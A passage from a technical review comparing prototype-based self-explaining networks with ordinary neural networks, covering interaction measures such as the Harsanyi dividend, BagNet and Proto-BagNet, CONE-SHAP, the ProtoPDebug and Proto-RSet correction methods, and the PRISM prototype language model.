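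Two networks can carry the same amount of information about a label but represent different concepts. If half of the photographs show clay-colored sparrows, and both the head pattern and the wing bars identify the species perfectly, either mark carries one bit of information about the label. A network that represents only the head pattern would therefore get the same score as one that represents only the wing bars. Testing for shared information would require predicting one network's concepts from the other's embedding, as RSVC does.

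Carretero and colleagues also train OPAL and other prototype networks from three seeds and report how much their accuracy differs from that of the ordinary network with the same encoder. The repeated runs show whether a gap in accuracy is larger than expected by chance, but they don't measure how much the concepts vary from run to run. That variation may be greatest in the encoder's last convolutional layer, whose output ProtoPNet compares with its prototypes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA, found that networks trained from different starting weights learned similar representations but differed most in their last convolutional layer.

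Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, find prototypes in the features of a frozen vision transformer and use them to classify pictures of the digestive tract. They choose not to compare their method numerically with fully trained prototype networks, because a network with a retrained encoder could do better through either better prototypes or changed features, and a single score can't distinguish the two. They compare it only with other classifiers that use the same frozen features. This isolates the effect of the classification head, but it excludes the changes to the encoder that could give a prototype network different concepts.

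One way to isolate those changes is to extract prototypes from both encoders by the same method. Gautam and colleagues applied KMEx to both ProtoPNet's encoder and the ordinary ResNet-34. On MNIST, where both original networks were 99.4% accurate, the diversity score was 0.335 for ProtoPNet's encoder and 0.000 for the ordinary one. The higher score means that the k-means prototypes were less clearly separated in ProtoPNet's embedding, but the score depends on scale, so the difference may reflect only geometry. Gautam and colleagues did not test whether prototypes from the two encoders respond to the same images.

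## Whether concepts interact differently

The comparisons so far take concepts or image regions one at a time, but two networks can share every concept and still combine them differently. The toy networks C and D, for example, used the same two sparrow marks, but C averaged them and D multiplied them. To find such a difference in real networks, a researcher has to hide parts of an image separately and together, then check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

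### Measuring interactions between parts

Let $v$ be the score for clay-colored sparrow when only the listed parts are visible, with the eye stripe as part 1 and the wing bars as part 2. The earlier formula for an interaction then becomes

$$I(1,2) = v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\text{none}).$$

A positive value means that the two parts together add more than they do separately, and a negative value means that they add less.

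The Harsanyi dividend extends this to larger groups. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 to analyse bargaining among several players. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks, with parts of the input as the players. For a set $S$ of parts,

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

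where $v(T)$ is the score when only the parts in $T$ are visible and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. With three parts, this becomes

$$I(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) - v(1,2) - v(1,3) - v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(\text{none}).$$

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) gives an equivalent rule. The three-way interaction is the interaction between two parts when the third is visible, minus their interaction when it is hidden. For example, if the interaction between the stripe and the bars is 4 when the tail is visible and 1 when it is hidden, the three-way interaction is 3.

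The network's score equals $v(\text{none})$ plus the dividends of all the sets. The number of sets doubles with each extra part, so ten parts give 1,024 sets.

### Four ways to reach a score

These invented cases show where interactions can come from:

| Case | Neither part | Part 1 only | Part 2 only | Both parts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
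| Additive head, parts mixed in the encoder | 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Max pooling over two copies of one part | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the additive case, each mark contributes the same amount whether or not the other is visible. In a conjunction, the marks have an effect only when both are visible. The complete photograph scores 5 points in both cases, so only the altered photographs distinguish them.

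The third case also gives 5 points, and its head is additive, like the first case's. With both marks visible, the stripe's prototype has a similarity of 2 and the bars' prototype has 3. Hiding the bars removes their 3 points but also lowers the stripe's similarity from 2 to 1.2, because the encoder has carried information about the wing into the cell over the eye.

In the last case, both of the bird's wings are visible and match the same prototype equally well. Max pooling counts only the best match, so the second wing adds nothing. The interaction is negative even though the encoder has not mixed the two wings.

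A linear head therefore removes interactions between prototype scores, but parts of the image can still interact. ProtoPNet's explanation of the complete photograph would list 2 points for the stripe and 3 for the bars in both the first and the third case. An ordinary convolutional network usually ends in a linear layer too, which adds the contributions of the concepts extracted just before it. Any difference in how the two kinds of network combine image parts must arise before the last layer.

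Some of the interaction can arise in the prototype layer, where a researcher can calculate it. An ordinary head averages over the grid, so each cell contributes independently, but max pooling keeps only the highest similarity, so a cell's effect depends on the other cells. ProtoPNet's similarity formula also creates interactions within a cell. Suppose a prototype is (1, 1), with one number for a pale colour and the other for a striped shape. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, as before, a cell with neither property has a similarity of 0.40, a cell with one has 0.68, and a cell with both has 4.61. The interaction is 3.64, so the prototype behaves almost like a conjunction. An ordinary head with the class vector (1, 1) would give a cell 0 for neither property, 1 for either one and 2 for both, with no interaction. In these two respects, the self-explaining network is less additive than the ordinary one.

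The encoder's contribution has to be measured, because no short formula describes how its many layers combine the stripe with the bars. The encoder is also where training with prototypes could have changed the network most.

In ProtoTree, by contrast, some interactions are visible in the tree. If a picture reaches the answer "bird A" only when it has both a pointed beak and a crested head, the path is a conjunction, as in the second case. A path can also require that a feature be absent. If a pointed beak gives 5 points only when there are no red feathers, the beak and the red feathers have an interaction of −5. Each test still depends on an encoder, so the beak's similarity could vary with the colour of the wing.

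A researcher can also create an interaction by measuring it in probabilities instead of the scores before softmax. Suppose a rival species always scores 4 in the additive case. Softmax then turns scores of 0, 2, 3 and 5 into probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73, whose interaction is 0.36. The conversion to probabilities alone makes the marks seem to reinforce each other.

### Networks that cannot combine distant parts

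One way to find out how much interactions matter is to build a network without them. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) removed interactions between distant parts of an image. They swapped many of the ResNet-50 filters that mix neighbouring positions for filters that read one position at a time. The resulting network, BagNet, has a receptive field 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. It computes 2,048 numbers for each patch of that size, turns them into class scores with a linear classifier, and averages the scores over all patches.

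Let $\ell(x)$ be the score of a class for image $x$, and let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be changes to different places in the image. If these places are further apart than the width of the receptive field, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta_i)\big).$$

The effect of changing several distant parts of an image together equals the sum of the effects of changing each part separately, so these parts do not interact. Brendel and Bethge note that, as a result, five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

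BagNet was nevertheless fairly accurate on ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 87.6% of pictures. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. A network can therefore solve much of ImageNet without combining distant parts of a picture, although it can still combine features within each patch.

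Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks combine distant parts of a picture by dividing each picture into a grid of squares. They replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all at once. For each network, they correlated the sum of the changes in the class score from the single replacements with the change from replacing all the squares together. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger ones.

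Correlation can miss a consistent interaction, though. If hiding several squares together always had 80% of their summed effect, the correlation would still be 1. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of neurons (single units) in three small language models. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled by a slope of 0.78 to 0.83, explained 84–90% of the variation in the groups' effects, so a group's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than that sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs differed from their summed effects by more than the study's threshold. Many weaker interactions might account for the shortfall, and the study could not rule out interactions too small for its numerical precision. Neurons are not necessarily concepts, so these figures may not apply to concepts such as eye stripes and wing bars.

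Brendel and Bethge also tested whether BagNet's heat maps could locate the evidence that other networks use. They hid the 100 most important 8-by-8-pixel squares in each image and measured the average probability of the class originally ranked first. In ResNet-50, this probability fell to 0.263 when the 17-pixel BagNet chose the squares, but only to 0.379 when DeepLIFT, the best of the four post-hoc methods applied to ResNet-50 itself, chose them. BagNet, a separate self-explaining network, therefore located ResNet-50's evidence better than the post-hoc methods did, even though they had full access to ResNet-50.

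This suggests that the two networks rely on many of the same places, but it doesn't show that they combine the evidence from them in the same way. The same masks had less effect on deeper networks, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. Duplicate evidence could also explain the smaller effect, because hiding one of two matching wings changes nothing if the network needs only one.

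### Prototypes with a small receptive field

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) puts a prototype layer on a BagNet encoder. The resulting Proto-BagNet has a receptive field of 33 pixels, compared with 427 for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50. A prototype's similarity at one place therefore depends only on the 33-pixel square there, which rules out the third case in the table for parts that are far enough apart.

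Proto-BagNet differs from ProtoPNet in several other ways. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, and its score is the average of its five best matches instead of the single best. One extra loss keeps the prototypes different from one another, and another keeps each similarity map sparse.

Places in a picture still compete, because only the five that best match a prototype count toward its score. If eight places match equally well, hiding any one of them changes nothing, because another replaces it. Hiding four lowers the score, so their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, which are all zero.

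Djoumessi and colleagues trained Proto-BagNet to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. They compared it with three other networks on 498 test scans:

| Network | Prototypes | Receptive field | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 427 pixels | 99.4% |
| ProtoPNet | yes | 427 pixels | 99.8% |
| BagNet | no | 33 pixels | 98.8% |
| Proto-BagNet | yes | 33 pixels | 96.8% |

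In one experiment, the researchers hid everything in the test scans except the five best matches for each prototype. Proto-BagNet's score for ranking diseased scans above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9916 on the complete scans and 0.9918 with the rest hidden, so the rest of the scan had little influence on the answer. With the rest still hidden, they then hid the places that matched one prototype at a time. For prototypes of diseased tissue, this lowered the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans by 0.42 on average.

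These experiments show that the displayed places matter, but they don't measure interactions between them. Measuring interactions would require hiding the matches for two prototypes separately and then together, and using scores instead of probabilities. Combining distant parts would also help little in this task, because drusen are small enough to fit in one patch, whereas a bird species may be recognisable only from its head and wing together.

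### Interactions that different networks share

Comparing interactions can show whether two networks solve a task in the same way, even if their units don't match. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the Harsanyi dividend for such comparisons. They call a strong interaction a concept. One of their examples is the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner. A language model may respond to the two words together in a way it doesn't respond to either word alone.

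For each input, Li and Zhang counted a set of parts as salient if the size of its effect was more than 5% of the largest effect. About 20 to 80 sets usually met this threshold. They then measured what proportion of one network's salient sets were also salient in a second network trained for the same task. Some pairs of networks had the same design but different starting weights, and others had different designs. The proportion ranged from 0.5 to 0.95 and rose as they restricted the first network's list to stronger effects. For randomly chosen sets, it was usually below 0.05.

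This is encouraging evidence that networks trained on the same task share their strongest interactions, but the measure is lenient in several ways:

- Single parts count as sets, so two networks can overlap simply because both use the head.
- The measure ignores signs, so a set could raise the score in one network and lower it in the other.
- The threshold for the second network stays at 5% even when the first network's list is limited to its strongest effects.
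- The random sets come from all possible sets, including many large ones that are rarely salient in any network. Random sets of the same sizes as the salient ones would provide a stricter baseline.

The image tasks, such as recognising the digit 3, detecting eyeglasses, and distinguishing birds from pieces of background, were also easier than telling bird species apart. In another test, Li and Zhang made every bird blue and every background red, so colour alone distinguished them. Interactions among several parts then usually contributed little to the networks' scores. Interactions therefore depend on the shortcuts available during training, so a prototype network trained to ignore the background might learn different interactions even if the prototypes themselves had no effect.

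Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show that the extraction method can also change the result. They describe a network's output as a sum of AND interactions, which require all their parts, and OR interactions, which require at least one. In the earlier example with two visible wings, we can say either that each wing adds 2 and the pair has an AND interaction of −2, or that the pair has a single OR interaction of 2. Both descriptions give the correct score for every version of the photograph.

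One way to choose between such descriptions is to search for the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects, but the result can depend on where the search starts. When Chen, Lou and colleagues repeated the search on the same language model from different starting points, only 11–21% of the 100 strongest interactions of each kind were the same.

They also compared two sizes of the language model BERT, which were 91.3% and 93.3% accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive. For one sentence, the earlier method found that the models shared 16 of their 50 strongest interactions, while a new method found that they shared 25. For each set, the new method's loss penalises the strongest effect across the models more heavily than the others, so finding the same interaction in both models adds little to the loss. Part of the increase therefore comes from the method's bias towards shared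 interactions, as with universal sparse autoencoders.

Chen, Lou and colleagues found more similarity between ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on handwritten digits, which both networks classified with 100% accuracy. They suggest that well-trained networks may converge on a common set of interactions for a task. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) makes a similar claim about networks with state-of-the-art results, giving the language models Qwen and DeepSeek as an example. These comparisons do not include prototype networks, whose prototype layer adds its own interactions.

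Small groups of parts were more often shared than large ones. Measurement noise could explain some of this. If each score has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the dividend of a set with $|S|$ parts has variance

$$2^{|S|}\sigma^2,$$

because the formula adds or subtracts $2^{|S|}$ scores. The typical error is $2\sigma$ for a pair and $32\sigma$ for ten parts. Even if two networks have the same ten-part interaction, it could therefore be hard to detect in both.

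### Whether these interactions are concepts

The Harsanyi formula breaks down any score exactly, even an untrained network's. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the dividends could therefore be only a mathematical rearrangement. They defend the word "concept" by showing that strong interactions are few, recur across inputs and networks, and usually push the answer in a consistent direction. They still conclude that it is hard to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

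In images, interactions are an especially poor guide to the concepts a network uses. An interaction between a bird's head and wing shows that the network combines something in these regions, but not whether it uses their colour, shape or texture. Two networks could therefore have the same interaction between these regions and still rely on different visual patterns. A network can also represent an eye stripe as a concept without any interaction, by simply adding its effect to the score.

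Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few strong interactions under three conditions: interactions above a certain size are absent, confidence rises on average as more of the input becomes visible, and confidence does not drop too sharply when parts are hidden. They conclude that this sparsity depends on the task rather than the network's design. If so, a prototype network and its opaque counterpart could both have few strong interactions, but not necessarily the same ones. However, a classifier trained only on images of complete birds might not meet the third condition.

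The most practical objection is that the interaction can change with the baseline, which is whatever a researcher substitutes for the hidden parts. Suppose a network's score is $5hw$, where $h$ is the strength of the head pattern and $w$ the strength of the wing bars, and both are 1 in the photograph. If hiding a mark sets its strength to 0, the four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the interaction is 5. If hiding a mark sets its strength to an average value of 0.5, the scores are 1.25, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, and the interaction falls to 1.25, even though the network is the same.

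To mask parts of an image, Li and Zhang used average values from the whole dataset for most images but black for handwritten digits, while Brendel and Bethge used each square's own average colour. A flat patch on a bird is also unlike anything in ordinary training photographs. If a prototype network and an ordinary network respond differently to such patches, their measured interactions may differ even if they combine real bird parts in the same way.

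Most of this research comes from one group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Quanshi Zhang co-authored the papers by Li and Zhang, Chen, Lou and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues, so independent tests with other baselines would be useful.

### Sharing credit between neighbouring concepts

Many post-hoc methods score each concept as if it worked alone. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CONE-SHAP, which accounts for interactions when it divides credit among concepts. In the paper's example, strings are important evidence for a guitar, but without the guitar's body, a network could not tell whether they belonged to a guitar or a violin.

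Like ACE, CONE-SHAP cuts pictures into segments and clusters them into concepts. It then estimates a Shapley value for each segment, which is the average change in the score when the segment joins different groups of other segments. In terms of the Harsanyi dividend, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|},$$

so each interaction is divided equally among the parts involved.

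An exact calculation would need too many combinations for a picture with over a hundred segments, so CONE-SHAP considers only a segment's neighbours. Physical neighbours touch the segment in the picture, and semantic neighbours belong to the same concept. A segment of guitar string might have the adjacent part of the guitar's body as a physical neighbour and another piece of string as a semantic one. In their experiments, Li and colleagues sampled five neighbours for each segment and measured how hiding different groups of them changed the class score. A concept's importance for a class is the average value of its segments.

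They tested the method on 20 ImageNet classes with Inception-V3, an ordinary image classifier. Removing the five concepts that CONE-SHAP ranked highest lowered accuracy to 4.7%, compared with 17.9% for ACE's top five. Less than half of this advantage seems to come from the treatment of interactions, since hiding each segment on its own, which ignores its neighbours, already lowered accuracy to 8.4%. Leaving out either the physical or the semantic neighbours made little difference, giving 4.9% in both cases.

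Because CONE-SHAP considers only neighbours, it can also miss interactions between distant parts, such as the beak and the tail. The BagNet experiments suggest that these interactions are stronger in deeper networks.

For comparing two networks, the larger problem is that Shapley values include interactions without displaying them. These are the exact values for the four invented cases:

| Case | Interaction | Value of part 1 | Value of part 2 |
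|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Additive head, parts mixed in the encoder | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Max pooling over two copies of one part | −2 | 1 | 1 |

An additive network in which each mark contributed 2.5 points would have the same Shapley values as the conjunction. CONE-SHAP could therefore give identical explanations for two networks that combine the marks differently, so a comparison has to report the interactions themselves.

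### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured interactions in both a prototype network and its opaque counterpart. A good design could follow the four networks of Djoumessi and colleagues, which cover each combination of with or without prototypes and a small or large receptive field. Bird photographs would be a better test than retinal scans, since identifying a species may require several parts of the bird, and the usual dataset already labels where those parts are.

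The earlier controls for seeds, starting weights and cropping apply here too. Both prototype networks should use the same pooling rule, so that the five-match average doesn't become another difference between them.

The researcher would choose six parts, such as the beak, crown, breast, wing, belly and tail, and hide them in all 64 combinations. The score for each version would be the network's score for the correct species minus its score for one fixed rival, which avoids the false interactions that probabilities can create. Dividing by the difference in score between the fully visible and fully hidden versions would put the networks on a common scale. The researcher would leave out any photograph for which that difference is close to zero.

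This gives 15 pair interactions and 20 three-part interactions for each photograph. Larger groups would be more sensitive to noise. The researcher should compare the overall strength of the interactions, but also which parts interact and whether the effect is positive or negative, because two networks could have equally strong interactions between different parts. Repeating the measurements with at least two baselines, such as a blurred patch and an average colour, would show which results depend on how the parts are hidden.

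A second round would separate the encoder from the prototype layer by freezing each trained encoder and fitting the same kind of head to it, average pooling followed by a linear layer. Any remaining differences would then come from the encoders. To isolate the effect of max pooling in the original prototype network, the researcher could read each prototype's similarity from the cell that matched best in the unaltered photograph, even if another cell matches better after masking. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) tracks how interactions appear and disappear from layer to layer in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and its methods could help locate a difference inside the encoder.

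The same calculation works for a single concept if the concept's strength replaces the class score. RSVC could first identify a concept that both networks represent, such as the eye stripe. If hiding the wing weakens this concept in one network but not in the other, the two versions of the concept depend on different surroundings. This would directly detect the third case in the table.

To count as evidence, differences between designs would have to exceed those between seeds of the same design. If ProtoPNet and ResNet-50 differ with their own heads but not with the common head, the prototype layer is the likely cause. If they still differ with the common head, training with prototypes has probably changed how the encoder combines parts. If ProtoPNet resembles ResNet-50 more than it resembles Proto-BagNet, the size of the receptive field matters more than whether the network has prototypes.

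## What each approach costs and what it allows

Even without that experiment, people can compare how accurate the two approaches are, what resources they need, what their explanations guarantee, and how easily people can correct a fault. All four comparisons depend on which network the explanation describes.

### Two users with different needs

| Approach | Network described | Training needed | Correcting a fault |
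|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a frozen network | The original | At most a small extractor | Edit activations or weights, which creates a new classifier |
| New head on a frozen encoder | A new classifier with the original features | The head | Change the head |
| Prototype network | A new classifier with its own features | The whole network | Resume training, or refit the head |

Suppose a hospital's ordinary network misses a tumour, and an auditor has to find out why. A prototype network trained afterwards on the same scans might detect the tumour, or miss it for another reason, so its explanation would reveal little about the first network's mistake.

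A developer who hasn't yet chosen a network can deploy the prototype network itself, and its explanation then describes the system that makes the decisions.

### Accuracy and computing costs

Post-hoc extraction doesn't change the network's accuracy. A prototype network can come within half a percentage point of its opaque counterpart's accuracy, as TesNet did on birds, but poor training settings can lower its accuracy by more than ten points.

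Finding good settings takes most of the computing time. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) spent 72 GPU hours tuning ProtoPNet for each combination of three photograph collections and six encoders, a total of 1,296 hours. ProtoPNet needs little extra memory. With 2,000 prototypes of 512 numbers each and 400,000 head weights, it stores about 1.4 million extra numbers, which take up less than 6 megabytes.

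Extraction usually takes much less computation. The features of 100 photographs, with 49 cells each and 512 numbers per cell, fit into about 10 megabytes, and they can be factorised without training the encoder. But a researcher has to repeat the work for each class or layer, and someone has to interpret the results. Prototype networks also need interpretation, since a ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes to inspect.

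### Forbidding a prototype and resuming training

Inspection is worthwhile only if people can act on what they find. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting a ProtoPNet that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising a seabird by the water behind it.

The program first shows the user the training pictures that best match each prototype, with the matching regions highlighted. If a match looks like a shortcut, the user forbids it. The program then cuts out the region containing 95% of the prototype's activation, runs it through the encoder and adds the result to a forbidden list, either for one class or for all classes. The user can also mark good matches to keep. Training then resumes, and the user inspects the new prototypes, repeating the process until they find no more faults.

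Two extra losses enforce the user's choices. For each class, $s(p,f)$ is the similarity between a prototype $p$ and a forbidden patch $f$, and $s(p,g)$ is the similarity between a prototype and a good patch $g$. With $V$ classes, the losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{\text{classes}} \max_{p,f} s(p,f), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{\text{classes}} \min_{p,g} s(p,g).$$

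Suppose the clay-colored sparrow has two prototypes, whose similarities to a forbidden twig are 4.1 and 0.6. The first loss counts only the higher similarity, 4.1, so training pushes that prototype away from the twig. The twig stays on the forbidden list in later rounds, which discourages the network from learning it again. The second loss strengthens the weakest match to a patch that the user wants to keep.

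Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the method with planted shortcuts. Using five bird species, they added a coloured square to the training photographs of three, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. With one forbidden patch for each colour, their network performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs, though it still sometimes used the water, which was not on the forbidden list. An older method, in which people mark the relevant pixels of individual pictures, did not reach that performance even when every training photograph was marked.

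They then chose five species with misleading natural backgrounds. After two rounds of corrections, the average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of prototype activation on relevant pixels rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. A single round may not be enough, because for one species the network began to use a chain instead after the user forbade tree branches.

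The method also improved a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, raising its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on scans from different collections. The gain is large, but the classifier is still weak. If the score refers to the COVID class, labelling every test scan as positive would give 0.51.

ProtoPDebug relies on enlarged maps, so a user may forbid a twig when the prototype actually responds to the bird's head. Resuming training can also change the encoder, prototypes and classification head, so the corrected network may differ from the original in ways the user didn't request.

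### Removing a prototype without retraining the encoder

Proto-RSet, the method that Donnelly and colleagues introduced, keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and changes only the head. The calculation is then much simpler because, with fixed prototype similarities, the loss has a single lowest value, which ordinary optimisation can find. Near the best head weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

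$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$. All the heads whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with $w^*$ at its centre. This is a Rashomon set for the head alone.

To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the heads that give that prototype a weight of zero. These heads lie where a plane cuts the ellipsoid of acceptable heads. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable head uses that prototype, and the program warns the user.

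For example, suppose two prototypes for the sparrow's wing both have a weight of 1, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if the second weight stays the same, but by only 0.18 if the second weight rises to 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.2, Proto-RSet would therefore allow the removal only with the larger second weight. If the off-diagonal entries of $H$ were 0, raising the second weight would not offset the increase in loss, and Proto-RSet would not allow the removal. In a real case that Donnelly and colleagues describe, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

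The size of $H$ could make the method impractical. If each of 2,000 prototypes can affect 200 species, $H$ has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species, which reduces this to 4 million. At four bytes per entry, the saving is from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives eight times these amounts, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.)

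Computing the Proto-RSet of a trained ProtoPNet took less than 20 minutes in all 18 settings, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy stayed steady when the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. The formal limit applies to an approximation of the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new pictures.

In a user study, 31 people tried to correct a bird classifier trained with coloured squares in the photographs of 100 species. They removed an average of 81 prototypes in about 34 minutes. For comparison, Donnelly and colleagues applied other methods to the same choices:

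| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero, then refitting the head | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Refitting the head was almost as accurate as Proto-RSet and only four times slower, but it used a penalty to limit reliance on the removed prototypes, and some regained weight, whereas Proto-RSet kept their weights at zero.

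Setting a prototype's weight to zero removes it from the calculation, but the encoder still represents the coloured square. Because the receptive field is large, another prototype that appears to show a wing might respond partly to the square. To check, a researcher would have to cover the squares and measure whether the scores change.

The method was less successful on a skin cancer classifier. Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of its 21 prototypes were duplicates or focused outside the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network apparently depended on a prototype that seemed medically irrelevant, and no choice of head could correct that. Proto-RSet can add new prototypes from random training patches, but if the encoder never learned the right feature,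 only further training can supply it.

Proto-RSet is also a real counterpart to the toy networks A and B. Its heads share one encoder and one list of prototypes, yet they can have very different weights and nearly equal losses.

### What an edit does to a frozen network

People can also correct a fault found by post-hoc extraction, but the corrected classifier is no longer the original one. Tan and colleagues' exact split of a class vector $v$ makes this easy to see. Setting the contribution of part $\tilde{p}_j$ to zero in every picture is equivalent to replacing the class vector:

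$$v \longrightarrow v - \tilde{p}_j.$$

In the earlier sparrow example, the class vector (3, 2, −1) was the sum of a head part (2, 0, 0) and a wing part (1, 2, −1). Removing the head part lowers the clay-colored sparrow's score from 10 to 4. The encoder's weights stay the same, but the classifier can give different answers, so its accuracy needs to be tested again.

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to edit. If concept $j$ has strength $e_j$ and direction $d_j$, a researcher can subtract $e_j d_j$ from the feature vector $x$ while the network is running. This leaves the original weights fixed but adds a step to the network. Because ReLU makes the strength depend nonlinearly on the picture, no single change to a linear head has the same effect as this subtraction on every picture.

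A researcher can learn about the original network by removing a concept, recording how the score changes and then restoring the concept. If the edit stays in place, the earlier explanation describes the old classifier, and only the unchanged weights are still "frozen". An audit report should therefore separate the diagnosis of the original network from tests of the repaired version.

A frozen encoder also limits which faults an edit can repair. If the encoder represents the wing bars and a coloured square along a single direction, an edit that removes the square also removes the wing bars. Retraining could separate them, but it would produce a different encoder.

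### A language model with prototypes

The same choice arises for language models, on a much larger scale. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The main layers act as the encoder and turn that text into a vector $z$, and the head $W$ converts $z$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, add prototypes to this last step. Their design, PRISM, measures the cosine similarity between $z$ and each prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the strongest matches. The largest model keeps 32 out of 16,384. If $a_i$ is the strength of prototype $p_i$, the scores are

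$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,Wp_i, \qquad r = z - \sum_i a_i p_i.$$

Each prototype always favours the same tokens, given by $Wp_i$. In a children's story, after the words "can be fixed with a little", one prototype favours "bit", another favours "help", and a third favours "love" and "care". The explanation also shows training passages that activate these prototypes.

The residual $r$ is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained, so even random prototypes would give the same scores, as with Tan and colleagues' split. Training is what makes PRISM's prototypes different from random ones. One loss penalises a large residual, while two others pull each prototype towards its nearest token vector and each token vector towards its nearest prototype. PRISM has no projection step because a single training token would poorly represent the range of words that could come next.

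Removing the prototypes' contribution raised the prediction loss on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The prototypes therefore carried most of the information needed for prediction in that test.

Ley and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They compared each with an ordinary model trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven sets of questions:

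| Training text and model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

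PRISM had worse perplexity than the ordinary model in every pair. It matched the ordinary model's accuracy only in the largest FineWeb-Edu comparison, and that result came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer active at once, so it doesn't show that size alone closed the gap. On Nemotron, PRISM reached 49.75% accuracy with 50 billion tokens, slightly above the ordinary model's accuracy with 10 billion, so it needed up to five times as much training data to match the ordinary model.

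At 1.6 billion parameters and for the same number of tokens, the prototypes added 1.7% to the model's size, raised peak memory from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes and slowed training by 2.7%. They also made it faster to trace an answer to training examples, because PRISM can store a short record of the prototypes each training token activates. In a test on the 124-million-parameter model, searching these records was 470 times faster than a standard method that uses the whole network. The two methods ranked many of the same examples highly, but neither ranking is a ground truth.

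### Whether prototype training changes a language model's concepts

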